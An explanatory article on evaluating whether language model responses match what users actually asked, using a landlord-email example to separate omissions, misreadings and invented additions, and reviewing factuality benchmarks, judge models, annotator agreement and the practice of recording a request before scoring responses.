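# Measuring whether language model responses address the question the user actually asked

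## What it means to answer the question asked

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, usually a written request from a user. To evaluate one, researchers send it prompts and score its responses. The model being evaluated is the model under test. Factuality tests score whether the claims in a response are true or supported by a source. But a response can be entirely true and still be useless to the user, because it skips half of the question or answers a related question instead. Intent match is the degree to which a response does what the user asked, whether or not its factual claims are true.

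Whether a response is true and whether it answers the question are separate matters. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" answers the question but is wrong, while "Australia has six states" is true but doesn't answer it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, their survey of hallucinations, which are plausible but faulty outputs. A factual hallucination conflicts with known facts, while a faithfulness hallucination fails to follow the user's instructions. In their example, a user asks when Joe Biden took office as president and which opponent he defeated. A reply that gives only the date, January 20, 2021, is correct but doesn't name the opponent.

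### One request and four emails

Suppose a user writes this:

> My landlord wants to raise my rent by 8% in March. Draft a polite email of under 120 words asking her to delay it until June. Don't mention that I might move out.

Here are four emails that a model might write in response.

- One does the job: "Hello, I'm writing about the 8% rent increase due in March. Would you be willing to delay it until June? I would be very grateful."
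- One leaves out June: "Hello, I'm writing about the 8% rent increase due in March. Would you be willing to delay it? I would be very grateful."
- One argues against the increase itself: "Hello, I'm writing about the 8% rent increase due in March. I think 8% is too much, so would you please leave the rent as it is? I would be very grateful."
- One invents a reason: "Hello, I'm writing about the 8% rent increase due in March. I lost my job last month. Would you be willing to delay the increase until June? I would be very grateful."

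All four are short, polite and silent about moving out. To say what is wrong with three of them, an evaluator has to take the request apart. A constraint is one requirement in a request that someone can check separately from the rest. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, work with nearly the same unit, which they call an intent constraint: a short statement of a single requirement. The landlord request splits into about six. The response should be an email to the landlord, be polite, stay under 120 words, ask her to delay the increase, name June as the new date, and keep quiet about a possible move. ("About" six, because somebody else might count "an email" and "to the landlord" separately.)

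An omission occurs when the response ignores a constraint, as the email does by leaving out June. A misreading occurs when the response replaces a constraint with a different one. The user wanted to delay the increase, but the email asks the landlord to drop it. An unrequested addition is content, a change or an assumption that the request neither asks for nor implies. The job loss is an addition because, although it might be true, the user never mentioned it.

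Hao and colleagues write *C(q)* for the set of constraints in a request *q*. Ideally, the response depends only on *C(q)*. Otherwise, the model writes as if it had received a different set, *Ĉ(q)*. In the email without June, *Ĉ(q)* is *C(q)* with one constraint missing. In the email against the increase, "ask for a delay" has become "ask her to cancel it". In the job-loss email, *Ĉ(q)* is *C(q)* plus a constraint like "give a money problem as the reason". An evaluator who sees only the response has to infer *Ĉ(q)* from it, and two people may infer it differently.

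Hao and colleagues use slightly coarser categories than those above, with "misinterpretation" covering both replaced constraints and invented ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarises an article it made up. That is an unrequested addition, because the user did nothing to support the assumption that there is an article with those contents. Inventions should be kept separate from misreadings because an evaluator checking each constraint in turn will catch a misreading but can easily miss an invention.

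Li and colleagues' definition of a faithfulness hallucination has this gap. It counts a response as unfaithful if the response fails to satisfy at least one instruction in the request, explicit or implicit. The job-loss email satisfies all six constraints, so it passes. Adding an implicit instruction, "invent nothing", to every request would catch the job loss, but the definition still wouldn't distinguish an email with one invention from an email with ten, because each breaks the same rule.

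Some constraints also matter more than others. Hao and colleagues classify constraints as mandatory, important or optional, placing quantity limits in the important group and exclusions in the optional one. Under that scheme, the 120-word limit would outrank "Don't mention that I might move out". That order seems wrong for this user, because a 130-word email is a small nuisance, whereas telling the landlord about a possible move could permanently weaken the user's position.

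### How much of the request, and how much of the response

A complete measurement covers both how much of the request the response fulfils and how much of the response is relevant to the request. Similar measures for search engines are called recall (the share of the relevant pages that a search finds) and precision (the share of the pages it finds that are relevant). The counts below are for the four emails, leaving out the greeting and treating each sentence as one unit of content.

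| Email | Constraints it fulfils | Sentences the request warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Leaves out June | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Argues against the increase | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Invents a job loss | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

The omission lowers only the number of constraints met, and the invention lowers only the number of warranted sentences. The misreading lowers both because it replaces the delay with something else. It also loses the June date, since there is no longer a delay to date, and the evaluator must decide whether to count this as one error or two. A test that counts only constraints would give the job-loss email full marks despite its invention.

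These numbers are crude. A user who sends the job-loss email without reading it closely may have told the landlord a lie, and "three sentences out of four" hardly reflects that. A request also warrants what it implies, as well as what it states. For example, a request for a polite email warrants "I would be very grateful", even though the user didn't ask for those words.

### The words and the purpose behind them

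The stated request is what the user's words literally ask for, which here is an email with six properties. The intended request is what the user wants to achieve, as the user says or as an informed reader would infer from the context. Here that is presumably three more months at the old rent, without damaging the relationship with the landlord. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) makes the same distinction between a message's literal content and its communicative intent, meaning what the sender was trying to accomplish by sending it.

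The stated and intended requests are similar in the landlord case, but in ordinary speech they often aren't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a person who hears "Could you close the door?" closes the door and does not usually say "Yes". In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark analyses "Can you tell me what time it is?" as a literal question about the listener's ability, which also serves as an indirect request for the time. "Yes, I can, it's six" answers both. "It's six" is also enough, since anyone who gives the time has shown that they can. "Yes, I can" fails because it doesn't give the time. Clark's rule is that an expected response must at least address the final meaning in the chain, which is what the speaker actually wanted.

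A good reply is sometimes not the one the asker expected. If someone asks when the museum closes tonight and it hasn't opened today, the helpful reply is to say so. Clark classes this reply as cooperative but unexpected. An evaluator who marked it down for not giving a closing time would penalise the best reply available.

The same words can also be meant as different requests depending on who says them. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is normally a request for the departure time, but from a parent leaving a child at the station, it may be a yes-or-no question to check that the child knows. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, by Perrault and Allen, gives this example and presents rules for inferring a speaker's goal from what the speaker says. One simple rule is roughly that if you believe someone wants to do something, it is plausible that they want its effects. Perrault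 and Allen built the rules into a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station. They acknowledged that no such rule guarantees a correct conclusion, so the program had to rate competing interpretations by plausibility.

AI developers now include this distinction in the documents that set out how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant has followed the instruction literally, and the user had no chance to stop it, whereas they could read a draft email before anything happened.

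### Why a good answer may say more than the question asked

If the intended request counts, then so does some content that nobody literally asked for, and an evaluator needs a way to tell welcome extras from unwelcome ones. The usual starting point is the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a joint effort with a purpose that both parties accept, and his Cooperative Principle asks each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. Under it he places more specific rules, which he calls maxims. The maxims of quantity tell a speaker to be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. The maxim of relation is simply "Be relevant." Truthfulness has a heading of its own, quality, so the scheme already keeps being right apart from saying enough and staying on the point. (A last heading, manner, covers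 clarity and brevity.)

Grice illustrates the maxims with examples of practical help. Someone repairing a car who needs four screws wants a helper to pass four, not two or six. Someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. In a response, two screws correspond to an omission and six to an unrequested addition. The book is harder to classify. It resembles a misreading if the helper hands it over instead of the flour, but it is another addition if the helper hands over both.

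His best-known example of saying too little is a reference letter for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know the reader wants more and has chosen not to provide it. Readers draw such conclusions from gaps in a model's text too, even though the gaps may not be deliberate. If a model drafts a tenant's request to delay a rent increase without giving a date, the landlord may well suppose that the tenant wants to put the increase off indefinitely.

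Grice was less sure about the rule against saying too much. He thought excess information might only waste time, though it can also raise side issues and mislead hearers who assume the speaker had some reason for including it. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already covers such cases, which would make a separate rule unnecessary. The extra detail in the job-loss email could do much more harm than wasting the landlord's time. The landlord will assume that the tenant mentioned the job loss for a reason, and may start to wonder whether the tenant can pay any rent at all.

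Helpful people often give more information than they were asked for. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a café that has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay but no iced tea. If a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?", "no" is a valid answer, but a natural one is "I'm sorry, we don't have iced tea, but we have iced coffee!" Hardly anyone would mention the Chardonnay. According to the theory the paper draws on, a good answer resolves the asker's decision problem. The customer is choosing a drink, and the iced coffee is relevant to that choice in a way the wine is not. An evaluator can therefore ask whether any extra information helps the user make the decision or do the task that prompted the request.

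A response can reasonably include extra detail even when nobody can name the decision it serves. Grice points out that people often pass on information without knowing how the hearer will use it, and that they sensibly include a detail if it is likely to settle several questions the hearer might have later. But a response can assume too much about the user's goal and leave the question unanswered. In an example from Perrault and Allen, a customer asks a store clerk, "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. Most customers would consider this good service, but one who wanted to look at the steaks first still doesn't know where they are.

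The maxims can also conflict. If the user hasn't given the landlord's name, a model could open with "Dear Ms Harper", which looks more complete than "Hello" but has no basis. Grice would call this a clash between quantity and quality, and the plainer greeting is better.

Under Grice's maxims, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, but the maxims don't define how much that is. Grice admitted that he found the questions underlying "Be relevant" exceedingly difficult. Without a general theory, an evaluator has to settle the matter case by case in a request record, a written statement of what the user asked that is completed before anyone sees a response.

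### Benchmarks, rubrics, annotators and judge models

A benchmark gives different models the same prompts and scores their responses by the same procedure. Hao and colleagues built a benchmark of 20,068 prompts to test whether responses omit or misinterpret constraints. Many benchmarks in this area test instruction following, meaning whether a response meets the requirements in its prompt.

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking responses to one prompt. For the landlord request, it might include "asks for a delay until June", "has fewer than 120 words" and "gives no reason the user did not supply". A few lines of code can check the word count, but a reader has to judge whether the response is polite and whether it adds reasons.

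That reader may be an annotator, a person who labels responses according to written instructions. In *Did they answer?* (2021), for example, annotators read the questioning of witnesses and decide, among other things, whether the witness answered. They label a partial answer, or an answer to a different question, as a "shift". The annotators need no training in linguistics, because the instructions lead them through a series of intuitive questions. They still have to use judgement. When a witness shifts the question, one annotator may see a dodge where another sees a fair correction of a false assumption.

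The reader may also be a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses. In the scoring method of Hao and colleagues, for instance, a language model checks one constraint at a time and returns 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. A constraint such as "names June as the new date" is easy to check. Checking "asks her to delay the increase" is harder because the judge model must distinguish a request for a delay from "please leave the rent as it is", and it can make the same mistake as the model under test.

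## What factuality tests score and what they leave out

Factuality scores exist for most well-known language models. Whether they can serve as a rough guide to intent match depends on how each test scores a response that is true but doesn't address the request. The table below sorts four responses to the earlier question about when Joe Biden took office as president and which opponent he defeated.

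| | Addresses the request | Doesn't address the request |
|---|---|---|
| True | "He took office on January 20, 2021, after defeating Donald Trump." | "He was vice president under Barack Obama." |
| False | "He took office on January 20, 2020, after defeating Mitt Romney." | "He was vice president under Bill Clinton." |

Any factuality test tries to separate the top row from the bottom row. Some of them also separate the columns, at least partly. (A longer response can of course have sentences in all four cells.)

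### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, which Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, consists of short factual questions with one reference answer each. A language model compares each response with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly modified version of this scheme for part of FACTS, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google. One FACTS question is "triphosgene boiling point (°C)", and the reference answer is 206 °C. A reply that triphosgene melts at about 80 °C would be true but would earn no credit, because it doesn't match the reference.

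When a short question has only one answer, a correct response also addresses the question, so a factuality score measures both. Li and colleagues build this overlap into their notation. They write *F(q)* for the set of acceptable responses to a question *q*, and for factual questions they define the correct responses as a subset of *F(q)*. This definition works only if "correct" means "correct as an answer to *q*". The melting point, for example, is correct chemistry but isn't in *F(q)* because it doesn't answer *q*.

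The overlap comes partly from how researchers choose the questions. Cheng and colleagues require each of their 2,104 short questions to ask for a single fact, have only one correct answer, and make clear what type of answer it calls for. A model can't answer only part of a question that asks for one fact, and it is unlikely to misread one whose meaning is clear. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the model will address everything in a request like the landlord email, which has about six constraints.

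It is also hard to tell from the marks why a response failed. Cheng and colleagues report the share of "not attempted" responses as a hedging rate, which was 13.3% for GPT-5 and 1.9% for o3, an older OpenAI model. But a true reply to a different question could also be marked "not attempted", and it would then be counted as hedging.

A misreading can also look like a factual error. In the part of FACTS that uses images, one user sends a photo of a Mexican locomotive and asks, "What is this and what year was it introduced?" The reference answer is 1949. The response gives 1939 for the model line and 1945 for when this particular engine was built, and the judge model marks both dates as contradictions. But 1939 may well be correct if "it" means the model line. A developer trying to fix the model would want to know whether it misread the question or had the facts wrong, since teaching it more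 about trains won't help it interpret the question.

### Checking a long response claim by claim

A long response rarely has a single reference answer to compare it with. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe the dominant alternative, which breaks a response into atomic claims (statements of one fact each) and looks for documents that support each claim. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. The score is the response's factual precision:

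precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the response

The question does not appear in this formula. Here is what happens to three responses to the Biden question:

- "He was vice president under Barack Obama. He was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania." Both claims are true, so precision is 100%.
- "He took office on January 20, 2021." The only claim is true, so precision is again 100%.
- "He took office on January 20, 2021, after defeating Donald Trump. It was his second run for president." The last claim is false (it was his third run), so precision is 67%.

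Only the last response answers the whole question, and it gets the lowest score. The problem is smaller for writing short biographies, the task Min and colleagues had in mind, because nearly any true fact about a person fits a request for their biography.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFE, which partly fixes this. A language model splits the response into facts and decides whether each one is relevant to the prompt. SAFE drops the irrelevant facts and checks the rest with web searches. If the relevance step works, the facts about Obama and Scranton don't count towards the score.

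The step drops irrelevant facts but doesn't penalise them, so a response with two relevant facts and twenty irrelevant ones has the same precision as a response with only the two relevant ones. It also checks only facts that are in the response, so it can't detect a missing one. The reply that gives only the date of Biden's inauguration passes because the date is relevant and true.

### Checking a response against a document

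Other tests measure whether a response stays within a text that the user supplied. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,719 prompts with the help of human raters for *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request about it, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. A judge model marks the response accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

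Such a test can be applied to the four landlord emails by using the user's message as the document. The email that leaves out June passes, since everything in it comes from the user. The email that argues against the increase probably passes too, because a judge would treat "I think 8% is too much" as an opinion that needs no support. The job-loss email fails because nothing in the user's message supports the claim. A grounding test can therefore detect an invented claim that a constraint-by-constraint check misses, but it does not detect the omission or the misreading, which that check would find.

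#### Why FACTS Grounding has an eligibility check

A test that fails a response for a single unsupported claim favors responses that make very few claims. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this sentence, but the user learns nothing from it. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a model could get a high factuality score by writing short, evasive responses, so they added a check that disqualifies such responses.

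The check uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, including those that the type of task implies, and ranks them by importance. It then assesses the response on each instruction in turn, comparing it with a baseline response. Finally, it rates the response as having no issues, minor issues or major issues in following instructions. If all three judges find major issues, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it.

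This part of the factuality benchmark tests whether a response matches the user's intent, but very leniently. Jacovi and colleagues required the judges to agree before removing a response because they wanted to exclude only the worst ones and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. A response that covers two of three requested topics could easily pass.

The judges were also not very accurate. When Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 responses with known labels, the judges were right about 67% to 70% of the time. Going by the published error rates, giving every response the same label would have been right about 67% of the time. On the likeliest reading of those rates, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the responses it should have rejected. Requiring all three judges to agree before rejecting a response can only let more through.

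The judges may have struggled partly because of what they were given. All three did better with a prompt that included the user's request but not the document. Without the document, a judge can tell that "challenges in Q3" isn't a reason, but it can't tell whether three specific reasons in a response are the main ones in the report. It may also miss instructions elsewhere in the prompt. In one FACTS Grounding example, the user asks which famous economists a text mentions, while a separate instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each.

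The check lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the lead, falling from 85.8% to 82.9%, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental at 83.6%. A small drop could mean that models rarely dodge the request, but given the judges' error rates, it could also mean that the judges rarely detect it when they do.

#### The current version

Cheng and colleagues released a second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025. It keeps the same prompts and eligibility check but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as the new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported GPT-5.2 in the lead with 76.17%. These scores are lower than those from the first version even though the models are newer, but the judges changed, so the drop doesn't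 show that models got worse.

A score of 74.2% means that about a quarter of the responses failed, either because they contained an unsupported claim or because they were ineligible, meaning they didn't address the request. Readers can't tell from the combined score how many failed for each reason. The share of ineligible responses would be more useful to an evaluator interested in intent match.

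### Benchmarks that score completeness or relevance separately

The image-based part of FACTS scores coverage and contradictions separately. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge model checks whether the response covers them and whether it contradicts anything. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 68.4%. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same (44.1% and 46.1%) because a response has to pass both checks to count. Gemini 3 Pro is the better choice here for a user who mostly worries about missing information, but a reader can't tell that from the overall score.

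Chen and colleagues take completeness much further in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Each question has a rubric with about 15 checks on average, in three tiers: content that a correct answer must contain, content that improves it, and background. A judge model decides whether the response meets each check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is

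*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) ÷ (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks met, partially met, missed and contradicted. Suppose a response meets seven checks out of ten. If it misses the other three, it scores 70%, but if it contradicts them, it scores only 1/13, or about 8%. The overall score gives the tiers weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from most to least important.

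Even with this heavy penalty for falsehoods, omissions did most of the damage. The best of the 14 models scored 58.7%. These are three of them:

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro if only contradictions counted, even though GPT-4o leaves out more than half of what the rubrics require. Leaving things out also gives a model fewer chances to be wrong. Some of these omissions occur because the models fail to recognize the object in the photo. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question and removed the photo, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's to 56.5%.

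GAMUT measures completeness, which differs somewhat from giving users what they asked for. Many of its checks cover helpful extras, and Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that a response with only the essential content would get roughly a passing score, even though it might fully satisfy someone who wanted a brief answer. Irrelevant content mostly doesn't affect the score. If a rubric lists seven acceptable dishes and the response names an eighth, the score stays the same.

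The rubrics may also favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first. It drafted them, and human annotators then revised them. Chen and colleagues showed that the ranking stays the same when Claude Opus 4.8 is the judge, which is good evidence that Gemini doesn't favour its own responses when judging. But both judges used the same rubrics, so changing the judge wouldn't reveal whether the rubrics favour the sort of facts that Gemini tends to mention.

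For a direct score of relevance, one has to look at OmniEval, the scoring method that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniBench*, apply to 1,267 questions in Chinese. It gives separate scores for factuality, completeness and relevance, among other qualities. Relevance has two components, each of which a judge model rates from 1 to 5: how well the response serves the core intent of the question, and how far it avoids redundant content. Wang and colleagues tested seven AI applications with web search and extended reasoning switched on, including these four:

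| Application | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 74.5 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini | 71.9 | 85.3 | 96.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 69.6 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Yuanbao | 66.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 |

The factuality and relevance rankings differed. Perplexity came first of the seven for factuality but fifth for relevance, while Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, came last for factuality but third for relevance.

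I would not lean too hard on the relevance numbers themselves, however.

Averaging the two components hides which one was low. A response that fully serves the intent but is padded (5 and 3) gets 75 out of 100, and so does a concise response that only half serves it (3 and 5). Wang and colleagues also kept only questions with a clear subject and an explicit intent, which removes the requests that models are most likely to misread. OmniEval's overall scores agreed well with the preferences of more than 100 users, but those users chose the more "useful" of two responses, and nobody checked the relevance scores separately.

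A true, complete response can still serve the user badly if the important part is hard to find. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of privacy, safety and security advice, scores the facts in a response separately from its delivery, which includes clarity and succinctness. GPT 5.0 had one of the lowest rates of false or misleading content (7%). But it often buried key details, so it met only 82% of the delivery criteria, the lowest share of the 11 models compared.

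### Whether instruction following is a separate ability

Separate scores for factual knowledge and following requests would add little if models that were better at one were always better at the other. Patterns across many models and tests can show whether this is true. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, looks for these patterns using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for analysing exams. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ai2's version allows for several underlying abilities, so a question can depend on more than one.

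Ai2 analysed the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The two main abilities that emerged were safety and general reasoning, not instruction following.

This is much weaker evidence against a separate ability than it seems. Ten of the 16 benchmarks tested safety and the other six tested general reasoning, so the analysis would be expected to find those two and miss any ability the benchmarks didn't test. To settle the question, someone would have to add tests such as IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, or FaithQA, Hao and colleagues' benchmark of missed and misread constraints, and run them alongside factuality tests on the same models.

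The audit gives a reason to be careful with benchmark labels. Researchers usually group BBQ, a test of social bias, with safety benchmarks, but Ai2 found that its scores follow general reasoning much more closely. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires the model to keep track of who is who. An instruction-following test could have the same problem. A model may fail a request with six constraints because it loses track of them or because it understood one differently from the user.

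## Writing down what was asked before seeing a response

To tell whether a model misunderstood a request, an evaluator has to know what the user meant. Suppose the evaluator of the landlord email first reads the response, "I think 8% is too much, so would you please leave the rent as it is?" It's polite and about the rent, and most tenants would rather have no increase than a late one, so the evaluator may well decide that this is roughly what the user wanted. An evaluator who had already written down "asks for a delay until June" would notice the mistake at once.

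Search-engine research gives some idea of how often people revise their reading of a request. Law, Bennett and Horvitz, in *The Effects of Choice in Routing Relevance Judgments*, asked 26 people to write down up to three things a searcher might have wanted from a query, and to mark the likeliest. The participants then rated five web pages for that query and could change what they had written. Those who had no choice of query changed at least one guess for 29% of queries, and changed the likeliest guess for 20%. Those who picked each query from a set of five did so for 15% and 14.5%. (Mere rewordings didn't count.)

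Some of these changes were surely improvements, since a person who doesn't recognise a product code can learn what it is from the first page of results. The queries came from a search log, so nobody could ask the searchers which guess was right. Either way, the participants' idea of the question depended partly on the results they were rating. A language model's response probably affects that idea more than a web page does, because the model wrote it for that request.

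People also tend to accept plausible suggestions from a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which annotators labelled quotes from community conversations in New York with themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the annotators' labels included 40% of GPT-4's. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, they worked no faster, but that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. With suggestions shown as text, GPT-4's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels had not changed.

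If evaluators let the model under test draft the request record and then ask people to approve it, they should expect a similar problem, although interpreting requests is a different task from labelling interviews.

If a response relies on a fair reading of the question that nobody had thought of, the evaluator can add that reading to the record, keep the old version on file and score every response again. The comparison stays fair as long as the evaluator scores every model against the same record.

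### Asking the user

The user is the obvious person to ask. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured how much a searcher's own knowledge affects evaluations of search results. They collected 23,530 queries from the Google histories of paid assessors. In six experiments, assessors saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had issued the query. Each query went to its owner and five other assessors, and nobody told the owners which queries were theirs.

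In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built one set to be worse on average. Owners preferred the better set more strongly than non-owners in all five, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. The table shows how many assessors are needed to establish that the better set was better.

| What made the worse set worse | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|
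| Google's results 42–50 instead of 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place in a list of lower results | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The people who typed the queries helped most when the worse results came from a slightly different query. That experiment is also the closest to a case where a language model's response leaves something out. For example, the person who typed "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" knows whether "Mastercard" matters.

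One weakness is that "better" here means Google ranked the results higher. Owners had already used Google for these queries, so they may sometimes have recognised the list. Recognition can't explain the experiment with results 42–50, where neither set looked like Google's usual first page and owners still did significantly better.

The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked the change, while owners were neutral. The data from live traffic was also neutral. Chouldechova and Mease couldn't reveal what the change was, so it's hard to rely much on this result.

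Query owners are difficult to recruit because researchers can't track down whoever typed a query in a search log. Owners also drop out of long studies. They choose which queries to share, and those in Chouldechova and Mease's study had about half the usual rate of spelling errors. Dropping out is less of a problem for a request record because the user only has to write it once, whereas Chouldechova and Mease needed their owners back for every new comparison.

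Asking users what they wanted can be cheap. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, asked 712 people for recent conversations with language models and the purpose of each one. They paid crowdworkers about £1.50 for ten minutes and collected 1,846 usable cases. But each purpose was just one of six categories, such as "text assistant" or "ask for advice". "Text assistant" would fit the landlord request, but it would fit all four emails equally well. Participants also described their purpose after seeing the model's response, so the response could have influenced their descriptions, which is what recording the request first is meant to prevent.

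People can find categories confusing even when classifying their own queries. In *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012), searchers classified queries they had just entered, and outsiders classified other people's. Neither group produced satisfying results, and the researchers concluded that both had little understanding of the task despite detailed instructions. It's probably safer to ask in ordinary words what the email is for and what the user would hate to find in it.

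Long interviews find more flaws but take more time. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of a research assistant that writes reports on scientific papers, for 90 minutes each, or more than 30 hours in total. The users found nine kinds of flaw that automatic tests had missed, including proposed steps that drifted from the query. Judge models then tried to predict how satisfied the users were, but never did better than always guessing the most common rating. Balepur and colleagues also looked at 31 recent papers on personalization and found only two with studies of real end users.

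### Asking other people

When the user isn't available, an evaluator can ask several outsiders to interpret the request independently, but their agreement may not mean they are right. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues tested this in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, using 605 Google queries from 11 academics. The academics filled in a form recording what they had wanted from each query, and outside assessors then filled in the same form. The figures below are kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

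| What the form asked about | Between outsiders | Between outsider and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether the date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Text, image, video or map | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| To learn something, reach a site or do something | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| A specific result or general exploration | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Whether the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |

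On every question except the last, the outsiders agreed with each other more than with the searcher. One searcher who typed "photosynthesis" wanted pictures. None of the 33 queries for images contained a word like "image" or "picture", so two outsiders could easily agree that the searcher wanted text and both be wrong.

The landlord request is much more explicit than "photosynthesis". Outsiders should have little trouble with "under 120 words" but may do worse with tone. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people and language models labelled the emotions in other people's posts, and their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45. Annotators from the writer's group did only slightly better than the rest.

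These errors may not matter very much if the evaluator only wants an overall ranking. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics rate results again for a popular 2019 search test whose queries come without any description of what the searcher wanted. The overlap between assessors was only 0.15, compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies that provided descriptions. The older studies also used a simpler rating scale, which may explain some of the gap. Yet the search systems ranked in nearly the same order under the new ratings as under the old ones, with a correlation of about 0.9.

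But some systems fell substantially, and those built on large language models moved around a lot. So a test without a request record can probably separate a strong model from a weak one, but it's a poor way to choose between two similar models or find out which responses failed.

Specialised requests need a reader who knows the subject. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (2008) compared experts with generalists on programming and biomedical queries. According to Chouldechova and Mease's summary, the generalists paid too much attention to whether the query's keywords were prominent on the page. They became more accurate when an expert described what the user was looking for. This suggests having an expert write the record and less expensive people do the marking.

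No evaluator can hire an expert for every topic. Letting readers choose requests they understand, as Law and colleagues did, is cheaper, but it leaves some requests that no one chooses. For example, all eight people who could have chosen "usb-uart controller nokia 6610i" chose something else.

Experts are also prone to writing down what the user should have asked. A housing lawyer might turn the landlord request into a question about whether the rent increase is legal. Advice on that could be valuable, but legality isn't one of the six constraints, so the expert should record it separately.

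### Later messages and invented users

Users sometimes clarify an ambiguous request later in the conversation. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The assistant asks whether the budget applies to both genres, and the user answers that it applies only to thrillers. An evaluator can copy that answer into the record and then give the original request to the model under test.

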